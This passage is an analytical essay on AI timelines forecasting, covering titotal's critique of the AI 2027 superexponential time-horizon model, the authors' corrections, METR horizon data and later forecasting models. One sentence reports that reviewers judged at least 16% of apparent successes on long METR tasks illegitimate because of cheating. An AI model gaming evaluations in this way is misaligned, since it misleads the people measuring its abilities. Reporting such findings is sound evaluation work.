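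The write-up describes this rule only in words. In June 2025 titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, worked out the equation. (titotal is the pseudonym of a computational physicist, who had at first meant to ignore the forecast and wait for it to fail.) Let T₀ be the length of the first doubling and a the fraction by which each doubling is shorter than the last. The doublings then take T₀, T₀(1 − a), T₀(1 − a)² and so on. This is a geometric series, and the first n terms add up to

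t = T₀ [1 − (1 − a)ⁿ] / a.

Solving for the number of doublings that fit into a time t gives

n = ln(1 − at/T₀) / ln(1 − a).

A horizon that starts at H₀ has grown to H₀ × 2ⁿ after n doublings, so

H(t) = H₀ (1 − at/T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − a)).

The exponent is negative, about −6.6 when a is 0.1, so the horizon grows without limit as the bracket shrinks to zero at t = T₀/a. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months. After that point the formula gives no meaningful horizon. When titotal used it to calculate the horizon in 2030, he got a negative number with an imaginary part.

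T₀/a does not include the starting horizon or the threshold for a superhuman coder. The table, which leaves out AI's help with research and the smaller adjustments, shows how little these two values matter.

| Starting horizon | Horizon needed | Doublings | Constant 4.5 months each | Each 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
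| 15 nanoseconds | 1.5 months | 46 | 206 months | 45 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years | 52 | 234 months | 45 months |

titotal reports that a Reddit user tried the nanosecond start in the published code. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, but the median moved to 2035. About half the runs use a constant doubling time, and those runs need another 13 years to get from nanoseconds to minutes. The superexponential runs changed little, and many of them finished well within the 45 months because the model assumes that AI helps with research.

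titotal granted that a simulation can still use a curve like this, since each run stops when it reaches the threshold. But he thought that giving the curve 40% or more of the probability required strong reasons for choosing it over all the other curves that grow faster than an exponential, and he didn't find any.

### What else was wrong

The simulation drew the first doubling time at random from a range but used the same 10% reduction in every run, so it left out uncertainty about one of the numbers that matter most. The curve reaches Lifland's ten-year threshold in 51 months if each doubling is 5% shorter than the last, 37 months if it is 10% shorter, and 28 months if it is 15% shorter. Lifland and Jurkovic gave no reason for choosing 10%.

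titotal also ran the model backwards, which the authors hadn't done, and got an odd result for the part that represents AI's help with research. The model multiplies the speed of algorithmic research by a factor m, which rises from about 1.1 at the start to 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives. If x is the fraction of the distance covered so far, the published code computed

m = 1.1 × (8.5 / 1.1)ˣ.

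For dates before 2025, x is negative and m soon drops below 1, which would mean that AI was slowing researchers down. The backward run implied that AI progress was already 66% faster than in 2022. In the same write-up, Jurkovic estimated that AI tools had sped up algorithmic research by 3% to 30%.

titotal concluded that the equation was a bad choice. Lifland and Kokotajlo answered briefly in a comment and then at length in December 2025, in AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. Lifland explains there that he had meant to use a different equation and that the code had a bug. He had intended the part of the multiplier above 1 to grow exponentially, as it does in the group's later formula for coding uplift:

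m = 1 + 0.1 × (7.5 / 0.1)ˣ.

In this version, the multiplier never falls below 1. Halfway to the superhuman coder, it is 1.87, compared with 3.06 in the published code. Fixing the bug makes the median forecast about nine months later.

Working through the equations by hand with Lifland's median values shows how the curve and the bug each affected the date. The calculation starts from April 2025 and assumes that algorithms account for half of AI progress, as the model does.

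| | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Progress needed, at the 2024 pace | 77 months | 41 months |
| Arrival, code as published | July 2028 | December 2026 |
| Arrival, code as intended | mid-2029 | May 2027 |

The choice of curve moves the date by 19 months in the published code and by about two years in the corrected code. The simulation's median of August 2027 falls between the two curves' dates because Lifland gave the curves equal weight. The curve matters much less in the gaps method because it covers only one stage, and that stage needs fewer doublings. For that method, titotal found that Lifland's median would be four years later without AI's help with research.

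The write-up of the gaps method fits an S-shaped curve to past RE-Bench scores and predicts that AI will reach the top human level in 2026. It assumes a ceiling of about 2.0 for the scores, above the 1.5 expected from the best human. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data instead, the fitted scores had almost stopped rising. He then found that the simulation didn't use the write-up's fit. Each forecaster had entered a range of dates by judgement. Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031, several times as wide as the fit's range of about a year.

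titotal at first called this a clear falsehood, saying the write-up never mentioned the ranges. They were in a table he had missed, and he corrected his article and apologised for the word. He still thought that most readers would assume the fit fed the simulation. The authors answer that two forecasters couldn't have had different ranges if both came from one fit, which is true, though a reader has to be paying attention to work it out. They agree that the RE-Bench stage served little purpose and blame a lack of time. (titotal also withdrew a remark that an AI able to do a thousand-year task would be superintelligent, after readers pointed out that some existing software took a thousand person-years to write.)

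Many readers saw a graph in a side note to the story instead of the simulation's output. The graph showed a steepening curve through METR's data, but titotal discovered that the simulation hadn't produced this curve. According to the caption, each doubling got 15% easier, while the simulation used 10%. The graph also showed the newest AI model with a horizon of 30 minutes instead of 15, and the authors had left out GPT-2 and GPT-3 because they considered those models' horizons too short to be meaningful. Lifland had planned to include a real run of the simulation before publication but ran out of time.

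The graph mattered because the AI 2027 team used it to judge their forecast against new results. When new OpenAI models fell near the curve soon after publication, Scott Alexander, a co-author, wrote that this seemed to support one of their predictions. Kokotajlo wrote that it was far too early to call but that the data seemed consistent with superexponential growth. In their reply, the team apologise for the graph but point out that its curve was higher in 2025 than a typical run of the model, so the new results would have looked even better against the real forecast. That is a fair answer about speed, but a few fast months can't show that doublings are getting shorter, and the team accept that the results were mostly evidence about how fast the horizon was doubling.

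### Why the authors kept the curve

The AI 2027 team conceded many of the criticisms and paid $500 each to titotal and Peter Johnson, another reader who had gone through the model. Lifland had already revised the model in May 2025, prompted by Johnson, which delayed the time-horizon method's median forecast for a superhuman coder by 18 months. Together with the nine months from fixing the bug, this moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The team calls corrections like this normal in a young field, but these nearly doubled the median wait, from 28 months to 55.

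Only about six of those 27 months came from changes to the curve. In the May version, Lifland made doubling times start shrinking later in many runs and let the strength of the shrinking vary. The biggest single change, which accounted for 13 months, was a better treatment of diminishing returns to research. By December, however, the authors thought they should have given superexponential growth a probability above 45%.

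The AI 2027 forecasters dropped one of their original arguments. A footnote had said that companies now release models sooner after training them, and that this made superexponential growth more likely. titotal showed that shorter delays have the opposite effect, because they make progress look faster from outside than it is. The forecasters also agreed that the recent speed-up in METR's data was weak evidence. That partly answers a commenter who had accused them of counting the speed-up twice, once as a sign of superexponential growth and again as a result of AI helping with research. The remaining support for the curve is two conceptual arguments.

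One argument for a faster-than-exponential curve is that time horizons are measured in human working time, so an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon. If a finite amount of effective compute is enough to build such an AI, the horizon must at some point grow faster than any exponential. METR had made this argument in the paper that introduced the measure. In April 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic mentioned it without endorsing it, because an AI's success rate might keep falling as tasks get longer. By December they thought it more likely that the rate would level off above 80%, or even rise, since a longer task also gives the AI more time to work.

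The other argument is about the skills that longer tasks require. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes more specialised knowledge, while going from a thousand years to two thousand mostly takes planning, splitting up the work, and noticing and fixing mistakes. Those few skills apply at every level of a large project, so an AI that improves at them should improve at all long tasks together. In *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds this persuasive for people too, arguing that someone who can sustain a project reliably for a year has solved most of what makes ten years hard. titotal doubts it. He thinks an amateur with tutorials can manage a week-long job, while a year-long job takes someone with years of experience, and that AI has far fewer examples of long jobs to learn from on the internet.

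The argument from infinite horizons, if right, shows that growth must speed up eventually, but not that this starts at a horizon of 15 minutes, as it did in the April model. Lifland's own intuitions suggest a later start. He estimated how much harder some jumps in task length are than others, without looking at what his answers would imply for the model. His estimates implied that each doubling gets about 7% easier between tasks of hours and tasks of weeks, and 30% easier between weeks and years. He concluded that the curve was too aggressive at short horizons relative to long ones, but found no better curve that was equally simple.

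The curve also implies some strange events. In the discussion after his critique, titotal pointed out that at the median settings the horizon goes from one thousand to ten thousand working years in about five weeks, and asked what could cause this. Computation, data and staff hardly change in five weeks, and AI's help with research can't be the cause because the model counts that separately. Even an AI working thirty times as fast as a person would need 33 years to finish a single thousand-year task. A defender could reply with the most extreme form of the claim about skills, that by then the AI has the general skills and the length of the task no longer matters.

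The forecasters have a better answer to the nanosecond test, which is that how easy a doubling is depends on how capable AI already is, not on the date. Anyone who lowers the starting horizon should therefore also lengthen the first doubling, by sliding the whole curve to the right. Starting from 15 nanoseconds, the first doubling would then take about 16 years, and the climb to 15 minutes about 159 years. This removes the absurd result, which could not have affected the original forecast because every run started at 15 minutes.

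But sliding the curve doesn't make the choice of threshold matter more. Lifland's range for the horizon a superhuman coder needs went up to 1,200 years. Raising the requirement from 10 years to 1,200 adds 31 months to the forecast if the doubling time is constant, but only four months if each doubling is 10% shorter than the last. Lifland's large uncertainty about what the job requires therefore hardly affected the date in the superexponential runs.

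### Was it an extrapolation or a consistency check?

One commenter suspected that the authors had tuned the model's many free parameters until its output matched what they already believed. He gave real weight to their intuitions because they had a good track record, but he thought a curve drawn to fit intuitions was a completely different kind of evidence from a plain extension of a measured trend. Another commenter replied that nobody should have read the model as the source of the forecast. He thought the authors had general arguments for expecting powerful AI soon, wrote a concrete story, and then checked whether the story would require a huge break from existing trends.

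Lifland's account supports parts of both descriptions. He said he had tried not to tune the model to his beliefs but probably had to some extent, and he agreed that the number of free settings was a reason to distrust it. He also said that the modelling had changed minds. It first shortened his own timeline and later lengthened it, and it was a large part of why Kokotajlo moved to 2028. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview from August 2026, Lifland recalled that the story's date was close to Kokotajlo's median when the writing began. The timelines work came late, and moving the story by a year would have taken a great deal of rewriting. The supplement was mainly an explanation of the authors' reasoning. (The companion forecast of takeoff did influence how far apart the story's milestones fell.)

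So the model was closer to a consistency check. It was still useful because it could have failed, since slow enough doublings would have put a superhuman coder well beyond 2027 on either curve. But the superexponential curve made the check very easy to pass. At the median settings, that curve reaches any threshold within 45 months, even from a start in nanoseconds. With a constant doubling time and the bug fixed, the same medians give 2029, two years later than in the story. The first commenter made a similar point in reply to the defence, arguing that with so many settings to choose, a forecaster can find a trend to match almost any view.

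### Is the least bad model good enough?

titotal's wider objection was about standards. In physics, he wrote, people want a model to have a strong theoretical basis or a good fit to existing data before they act on it, and this one had neither. He had seen people base life decisions on *AI 2027*. He refused to offer a rival forecast, which he thought would only add to the overconfidence, and recommended plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty.

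Lifland and Kokotajlo reply that people can't avoid acting on some forecast. Their example is a student deciding whether to go to law school, which costs a lot up front and pays off over decades. A student who ignores AI is in effect assuming that AGI will take a long time, and one who avoids expensive commitments is assuming that it might not. They also think that "extreme uncertainty" is too vague to guide anyone. It could mean an equal chance of AGI in each of the next thousand years, or giving some weight to AI company staff who expect it soon, and these lead to different plans. Because the evidence doesn't allow a model without intuitive estimates, they see the choice as one between intuition alone and intuition with a model. They had said, with regret, that their own model was the best available, and had challenged others to do better.

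Calling the model the "best available" is a weaker defense than they need, because a model can be the best of its kind and still be uninformative, as the first commenter pointed out. Mowshowitz agrees that there has to be a minimum standard, but he thinks the model met it. He says that most claims about AI's future would fail much sooner under the same scrutiny, and that titotal's criticisms affect when these things happen but not the basic picture. But the date is all that a timelines model produces. The authors also make a stronger case for publishing, based on what others can do with the model afterwards. They wanted to show where their dates came from and to give other people something to correct.

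### What the open code caught

A Reddit user, Johnson and titotal each found something important to correct within a few months, using code that anyone could download. Nobody could have found a nine-month error in the bare statement that coding might be automated by 2027. But titotal found no trace of the graph in the public code, so he could see that its curve didn't match the model, but not why. Months later the forecasters themselves found another bug in the graph. The program had made each doubling of the horizon's logarithm 15% easier, when it should have done this for each doubling of the horizon.

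But access to the code wasn't enough to expose the problem. In *The practical value of flawed models*, another reader recalls trying the simulation and setting the chance of superexponential growth to about zero because it looked suspicious, without noticing how strangely the curve behaves. titotal wrote his article in his spare time, at almost the length of the write-up it criticises, and began only because the story kept spreading. The economist Tyler Cowen took the episode as proof that work on AI risk needs traditional peer review. Mowshowitz answered that this was peer review, and that it had worked. Traditional review would have come before the publicity, but the authors say that hundreds of people had commented on *AI 2027* before it appeared, and the errors still got through.

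The corrections did not resolve the main disagreement, which was over the curve. Both sides now accept that the speed-up equation was wrong, because Lifland could say what he had meant and anyone could compare it with the code. The curve can't be checked that way, and after months of argument the authors had more confidence in it than before. METR's 11 published data points couldn't settle the choice, as titotal showed by drawing six rival curves through them. People who think that forecasts depend on concepts can fairly say that the choice of curve was conceptual here and that it determined much of the forecast date. They have less reason to say that the model hid this, since the curve's equation let titotal show exactly what the concept implied.

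Readers who looked only at the graphs could not easily have known any of this. As first posted, *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders* said that its authors' final judgements differed from the model's results, and it showed forecasters who disagreed by years. It had no prominent warning that the model relied on guesswork. Lifland considered adding one after titotal's critique, but worried that people outside his circle would then dismiss a forecast he considered informative. He added the warning in December 2025, eight months after publication.

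## How much of a model can the available data settle?

When titotal criticised *AI 2027* in June 2025, forecasters had 11 published time horizons from METR and could draw almost any future through them. This is underdetermination, the situation in which several incompatible models fit the available data about equally well. titotal gave a clear example with two curves that each have three numbers to fit. One is the superexponential curve from *AI 2027*, refitted so that the 80% horizon starts at 9.5 minutes, the first doubling takes 4.6 months and each later one takes 8.4% less time than the one before. In the other, which he called quadexp, the growth rate rises steadily:

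H(t) = H₀ × 2^(Bt + At²).

Here H₀ is again 9.5 minutes, B is 2.17, A is 0.1, and t is the time in years from the spring of 2025. The table gives both curves' horizons in working time.

| Years from spring 2025 | Superexponential | Quadexp |
|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.8 seconds | 0.8 seconds |
| −4 | 4.0 seconds | 4.2 seconds |
| −2 | 33 seconds | 37 seconds |
| 0 | 9.5 minutes | 9.5 minutes |
| +2 | 15 hours | 4 hours |
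| +3 | 4 months | 27 hours |
| +4 | 800 years | 5 weeks |
| +5 | past infinity | 10 months |

The two curves differ by at most about 13% over the six years of data, far less than the uncertainty in METR's measurements. But by 2030, one curve has already reached infinity, while the other gives a horizon of some months.

titotal then drew six curves, each with a story about which points to trust. He endorsed none of them. The dates below are for the two horizons that the *AI 2027* forecasters thought a superhuman coder might need, a month and a half (Jurkovic) and ten years (Lifland).

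| Story behind the curve | A month and a half | Ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time, and the earliest points are too small to count | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027*'s superexponential curve, with Jurkovic's median settings | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| The fast pace of 2024–2025 is the new normal | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Growth is slowly speeding up (quadexp) | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
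| METR's exponential through all the points | 2031 | 2035 |
| Progress follows an S-curve that stops at ten hours | never | never |

### The case for levelling off

METR had considered S-curves and rejected them. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential, so small changes in the data can produce very different ceilings, and that METR has seen no sign of growth slowing. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) disputed this. They fitted an S-curve, by minimising the squared error, to the horizons of 15 models that were the best of their time, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth starts to slow, was 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

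An S-curve of this kind reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, lists 50% horizons of 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, released that April, and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, released that July. The fitted curve should therefore level off at a horizon of three to four hours.

By Ge and colleagues' measure, it fits far better than METR's line, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. But METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so every doubling counts equally, while Ge and colleagues fit the horizon itself, so the few most recent models almost entirely determine the fit. A curve that gave GPT-3 a horizon of five minutes instead of two seconds would be wrong by a factor of 150 but would barely increase their error. They say that the comparison isn't fair and that they tested their curves only on the data used to fit them.

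Their second model treats an AI's horizon as the product of two S-curves, one for the base model and one for the reasoning training that companies introduced in late 2024. A product of S-curves that rise one after another can look exponential until the last one flattens. The fitted inflection points are November 2024 for base models and June 2026 for reasoning. On this view, anyone who extends METR's line assumes that new breakthroughs will keep arriving often enough to sustain it. Ge and colleagues leave it to people who know the field to judge whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning is coming. They consider both this model and exponential growth plausible, and concede that nobody has validated the assumption that the two parts multiply.

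The simple S-curve failed almost at once. By 9 February 2026, the date on the paper, METR had already estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't among the 15 models, at about five hours. On 20 February it added Claude Opus 4.6, which it now puts at about twelve hours. The two-part model was also too low. It stays close to METR's original exponential until July 2026 and then flattens, but the exponential was itself too low: if GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes had doubled every seven months, it would have reached only about seven hours by July. These failures don't refute the argument about breakthroughs, which could also apply to a higher ceiling.

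### Which curves are left?

METR's tasks soon became too short for the best models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon. In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. On 20 November it published results on much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

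titotal's curves are for an 80% success rate, while these figures appear to be for 50%. But an AI's 80% horizon is always shorter than its 50% horizon, so a working week is enough to rule out the two fastest curves, which had reached a month and a half by the middle of 2026. They had looked doubtful for a year. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025 with an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, a commenter pointed out that *AI 2027*'s graph showed four hours by the end of that year.

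Judging the other curves requires a rough conversion from 50% to 80% horizons. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 5.5 times its 80% horizon. If that ratio still holds, a 50% horizon of one 40-hour week corresponds to an 80% horizon of about seven hours. For November 2026, METR's original exponential, starting from 15 minutes in March 2025, gives less than two hours and quadexp gives about two, so both look too slow. In March, Cotra likewise wrote that her January forecast of 24 hours at 50% by the end of 2026 already felt much too conservative.

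METR's horizons have reached seven hours, 70% of the last curve's ten-hour ceiling. At that point an S-curve grows at less than a third of its original rate, but METR's horizons are growing as fast as ever. titotal had already called the ten-hour ceiling arbitrary, and with a ceiling of a thousand hours, growth today would look almost exactly exponential.

The new-normal story has done best, at least on pace. (From 15 minutes, ten doublings of 3.5 months each end in early 2028, somewhat later than the date titotal read off his fitted line.) But the refitted superexponential curve has not been ruled out either, and the two are very hard to tell apart. For November 2026, the constant 3.5-month doubling gives an 80% horizon of 13 hours and the superexponential gives 5, on either side of the rough estimate of seven. For November 2027, they give 141 and 116 hours. They separate only in 2028, and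 by that November the constant doubling gives nine months and the superexponential gives 14 years. That evidence will come too late for anyone who wants to know in advance whether coding will be automated in 2028.

Theories about why growth sped up can be tested sooner. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, says growth rose from threefold a year before 2024 to about tenfold because companies were scaling up reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and error. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a sizeable share of computing power and can't keep expanding so quickly. In December 2025, Kokotajlo gave the same reason for thinking that growth would more likely than not slow within a year or two. There was no sign of a slowdown by November 2026, since a doubling every 3.6 months is still tenfold a year.

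### How solid are the points?

Even a single point on METR's graph is the output of a small model. METR gives an AI many tasks, estimates how long each takes a person, and fits

p = σ(β(log h − log t)),

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, σ is the S-shaped logistic function, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The fitted h is the 50% horizon. AI Futures Project members have worried about odd effects of this fit. Kokotajlo notes that an AI can get strictly better at some group of tasks and end up with a shorter horizon.

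In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis without assuming that METR knows exactly how long each task takes a human. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were much less stable. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be biased if more skilled people did the harder tasks, because those tasks would then look shorter than they should. Only METR has the data to check this.

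METR (2026) found similar weaknesses when it examined its own choices. Leaving out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public cut Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 40%. Correcting for noise in the human times might cut the best models' horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, reviewers also judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate because of cheating.

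The data reveal a good deal about the pace of growth but much less about the level. Forecasting Automated Coder requires both, plus a guess about what level is enough.

The measured pace of progress may depend on the scale used for task difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used data from 228 tasks and 26 AIs to estimate how human time converts into difficulty for an AI. Tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AIs, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR's 80% horizons crossed most of that range in 2024 and 2025, just when growth seemed to speed up. This can't fully explain the apparent speedup, since growth has stayed fast above 30 minutes, but it is a reason not to read the speedup as the start of superexponential growth.

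Lewis (2026) raises a more basic problem in *General capability*. To say that AI is improving exponentially, we need a scale on which each unit always means the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius always means the same amount of warming. No such scale exists for AI capability, so a straight line on one measure can be a curve on another. I think this is right about "capability" in general but less of a problem for forecasts of a particular event. The date when a company no longer needs its software engineers doesn't depend on the choice of units, though the forecaster still has to find a measure that predicts it.

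### A model with 33 parameters

When data are thin, forecasters can model the causes of progress instead of extending a trend. The AI Futures Model, published by the AI Futures Project in December 2025, does this in three stages. The first stage runs until AI reaches the level of an Automated Coder. It starts from METR's time horizon trend and a guess about the horizon an Automated Coder needs, then adjusts for slower growth in computing power and staff, for AI's own help with research, and for the possibility that each doubling of the horizon may get easier. The second stage covers research taste, meaning skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from them, and ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher, whose taste matches that of the best human. In the third stage, AIs improve themselves without people until they approach the limits of intelligence or run short of computing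 power for experiments.

The model has 33 parameters. Its makers say that data support only some of the values and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

With Lifland's median settings, the *AI 2027* model had put the superhuman coder in January 2027 on the superexponential curve and September 2028 on the exponential one. The new model gave December 2031. The group broke down the five-year gap from the earlier date:

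| Source of the change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI before coding is fully automated | about 2 years |
| Revised parameter values | about 1 year |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | about 1 year |
| Counting the computing power that experiments need | about 1 year |

Only about 0.6 years of this came from new measurements, which showed 80% horizons growing more slowly than expected. Most of the rest came from rethinking the model without new data. The old model had inadvertently assumed that research never gets harder as the easy discoveries run out.

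Writing the model down helped the group find the hidden assumption, which it might have missed for years if it had relied on intuition alone. But if remodelling can move a forecast by more than four years while the evidence moves it by seven months, any one version of the model gives much too narrow a range of forecasts. Lifland had allowed for this by setting his own median later than the *AI 2027* model's.

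The next revision, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), moved the forecasts earlier. Kokotajlo's median for Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. New data mattered more this time. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5, partly because METR had changed its tasks and the new set showed a faster trend. METR (2026) reports that the horizons it re-estimated on those tasks mostly stayed within their earlier confidence intervals, so small changes for individual AIs still helped to shift the forecast. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder needs from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him, a judgment that no measurement of horizons could have settled. At a constant four months per doubling, that change alone moves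 his forecast about six months earlier.

### The same question with eight

Kwa's February 2026 model at METR is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model. He built it and wrote it up in about 15 hours, aiming for something easier to understand and less sensitive to time horizons. In the larger model, the parameter that sets whether each doubling of the horizon gets easier or harder can move the Automated Coder date from 2028 to 2049. Kokotajlo also found that replacing his superexponential trend with an exponential one, and changing nothing else, delayed the Automated Coder date by five years, to 2034.

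Kwa leaves time horizons out. The share f of AI research that AIs can do depends directly on effective compute E:

f = σ(v(ln E − ln E₅₀)),

where E₅₀ is the effective compute at which AIs can do half the tasks, and v sets how quickly further growth turns into automation. Going from 50% to 99% takes a growth factor of e^(4.6/v). Kwa's range for 1/v runs from 1.5 to 4.2, so the factor is anywhere from about a thousand to more than 200 million.

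A short calculation comes close to the 2032 median of his full simulation. He assumes that computing power grows 2.6-fold a year and software efficiency 5-fold, or 13-fold combined. If automation starts at 37.5% in January 2026, the middle of his range, and 1/v is also in the middle of its range, steady growth at that pace brings automation to 99% in late 2031. The date moves to the end of 2028 with v at the fast end of its range, and to the spring of 2034 with v at the slow end. The full simulation also includes AI's help with research, rising difficulty and slower growth in computing power after 2029.

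Three of the assumptions are deliberately conservative. Growth in ability doesn't become superexponential by itself. AIs never automate all of the research, whereas the larger model's curve for coding rises towards 105% and so passes 100% at some finite level. The tasks left to humans limit the overall speed of research, as in Amdahl's law. His treatment of computing power, however, is more optimistic than the larger model's. AI still transforms research by 2035 in most runs, with output 300 to 3,000 times as high. A dramatic result therefore doesn't require full automation of coding or superhuman research taste, the most contested assumptions in the fast forecasts.

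The narrower range of dates is less impressive than it looks, because Kwa removed the disputed parameter by assuming, without showing, that growth isn't superexponential. The larger model's range of 2028 to 2049 may better reflect what anyone knows about that question, if horizons are the right thing to extrapolate at all.

He also writes that any reasonable timelines model will put superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress hits a wall or someone deliberately slows it. By a wall he means that computing power and staff stop growing so fast around 2030, no new architecture arrives, and companies find nothing new worth spending on. Ge and colleagues think something like this could happen. Past data can't show who is right, and Kwa doubts that anyone can test his model on the years before 2026, because AI did so little of the research then.

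### Three anchors in one model

By August 2026 Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had accepted much of the complaint about time horizons. They added two ways besides time horizons to estimate the effective compute that an Automated Coder needs, one based on coding uplift and the other on revenue. For the revenue method, they fit the leading AI company's annual revenue to Epoch AI's index of capabilities and guess how much revenue a company with an Automated Coder would have. Revenue has so far risen tenfold for every 15 points on the index. Each forecaster weights the three methods, and the model mixes the results.

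The shape of the curve matters less for forecasts based on uplift than for those based on time horizons, because uplift has fewer doublings left to go. Kokotajlo's threshold is only about four doublings away, while going from a horizon of hours to one of years takes ten or more. However, the data on uplift are worse. METR can measure horizons on fixed tasks, but estimates of present uplift disagree widely.

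Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him basically the same date. He had guessed the inputs before seeing the results, and took the agreement as a reason for somewhat more confidence. The agreement does deserve some weight, because test scores, surveys of engineers and sales figures can go wrong in different ways. But the three forecasters admit that they may have unintentionally chosen inputs that favoured their existing views, and Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before setting his inputs. The methods also differ only in how they set the requirement for Automated Coder. All three then use the same equations, with the same assumptions about computing power, staff and AI's help with research.

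### What is agreement between models worth?

Several other methods give roughly the same period. The AI Futures Project lists an update of Davidson's model, which gives the late 2020s or early 2030s, and Epoch AI's economic model GATE, which gives 2034. It also lists a simple extrapolation of AI revenue, which starts at $20 billion, grows 4.1-fold a year and reaches $100 trillion around the end of 2031. Kwa's 2032 falls within the same range. These forecasts concern different milestones, but someone who sees them side by side could easily take them for independent evidence.

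How much additional models improve a forecast depends on whether their errors are independent. Suppose that five models each typically miss by five years. If their errors are unrelated, the average of their forecasts typically misses by only 2.2 years. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average typically misses by 4.6 years, and adding a thousand more models of the same kind would only reduce that to about 4.5.

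Nobody has measured the correlation, but there are reasons to think it is high. Kwa started from the AI Futures Model and roughly copied its projection of computing power after 2030. He took his parameter ranges from other timelines models and from asking around. He was also the first author of the METR paper that introduced time horizons, which the AI Futures Model extrapolates. Jurkovic co-wrote the *AI 2027* timelines forecast and later contributed to METR's November 2026 results. Cotra, whose framework Davidson extended, now works at METR too. This overlap isn't improper in a small field, and it probably helps people catch one another's mistakes, but a shared blind spot could survive in every model. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how widely researchers, businesspeople and journalists, including Transformer's own, rely on METR's time-horizon dataset.

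titotal's six curves are a small example. Five of them reach a superhuman coder within about ten years, which looks like a strong majority until one remembers how he made them. As he points out, most of them assume that current trends continue, that a superhuman coder is possible soon, and that time horizons are a reasonable measure of progress.

There is still a good case for combining models. An average protects against a bug or a bad guess in any one of them, such as the nine-month error in the *AI 2027* code. Comparing models also shows which conclusions depend on which assumptions, and Kwa's exercise did this well. But an average probably can't correct for something that every model leaves out. One reader of the *AI 2027* debate suspected that forecasts agree because they all treat computing power as the variable that matters, and suggested instead building several simple models from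 quite different fields, such as economics, the history of energy use and the study of artificial life. The suggestion is sensible, but nobody has shown that a model from artificial life would help predict when AI will automate coding, and giving weight to a bad model doesn't make a forecast more robust.

The most important shared assumption is that AI's ability to do research improves smoothly as effective compute grows. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Google DeepMind researchers Genewein, Franklin and colleagues estimate that effective compute is growing about tenfold a year. They think this could produce linear growth in capabilities, exponential growth or anything in between. With so much uncertainty, they think a median date may not be very informative for decision-makers.

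METR's November results give some reason to doubt that one curve covers all research work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yet in August Halstead had cited preliminary results from another group, P-Zero Research, in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts' research taste on tasks with checkable answers. Kwa's model doesn't separate taste from other research skills, and the AI Futures Model measures taste on a single scale. If AIs are learning to judge checkable research much faster than uncheckable research, both forecasting models need another variable, and averaging the dates they predict won't correct for its absence.

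## Do growth models show what the dispute over an intelligence explosion is about?

Most of the forecasts so far concern when AI will be able to do AI research, but an older argument is about what happens afterwards. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good wrote that a machine cleverer than any person could design a still cleverer one, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. For decades people disputed this mostly in words. Growth models have arguably helped more with this dispute than with predicting dates, because they let the two sides name a quantity they disagree about.

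### The quarrel in words

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked what return an AI gets from using its own thinking to get better at thinking. He compared this to the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago in 1942, whose behaviour depended on k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron led to. With k below one, the reaction dies out. Fermi's team raised k to 1.0006, and the neutrons doubled every two minutes.

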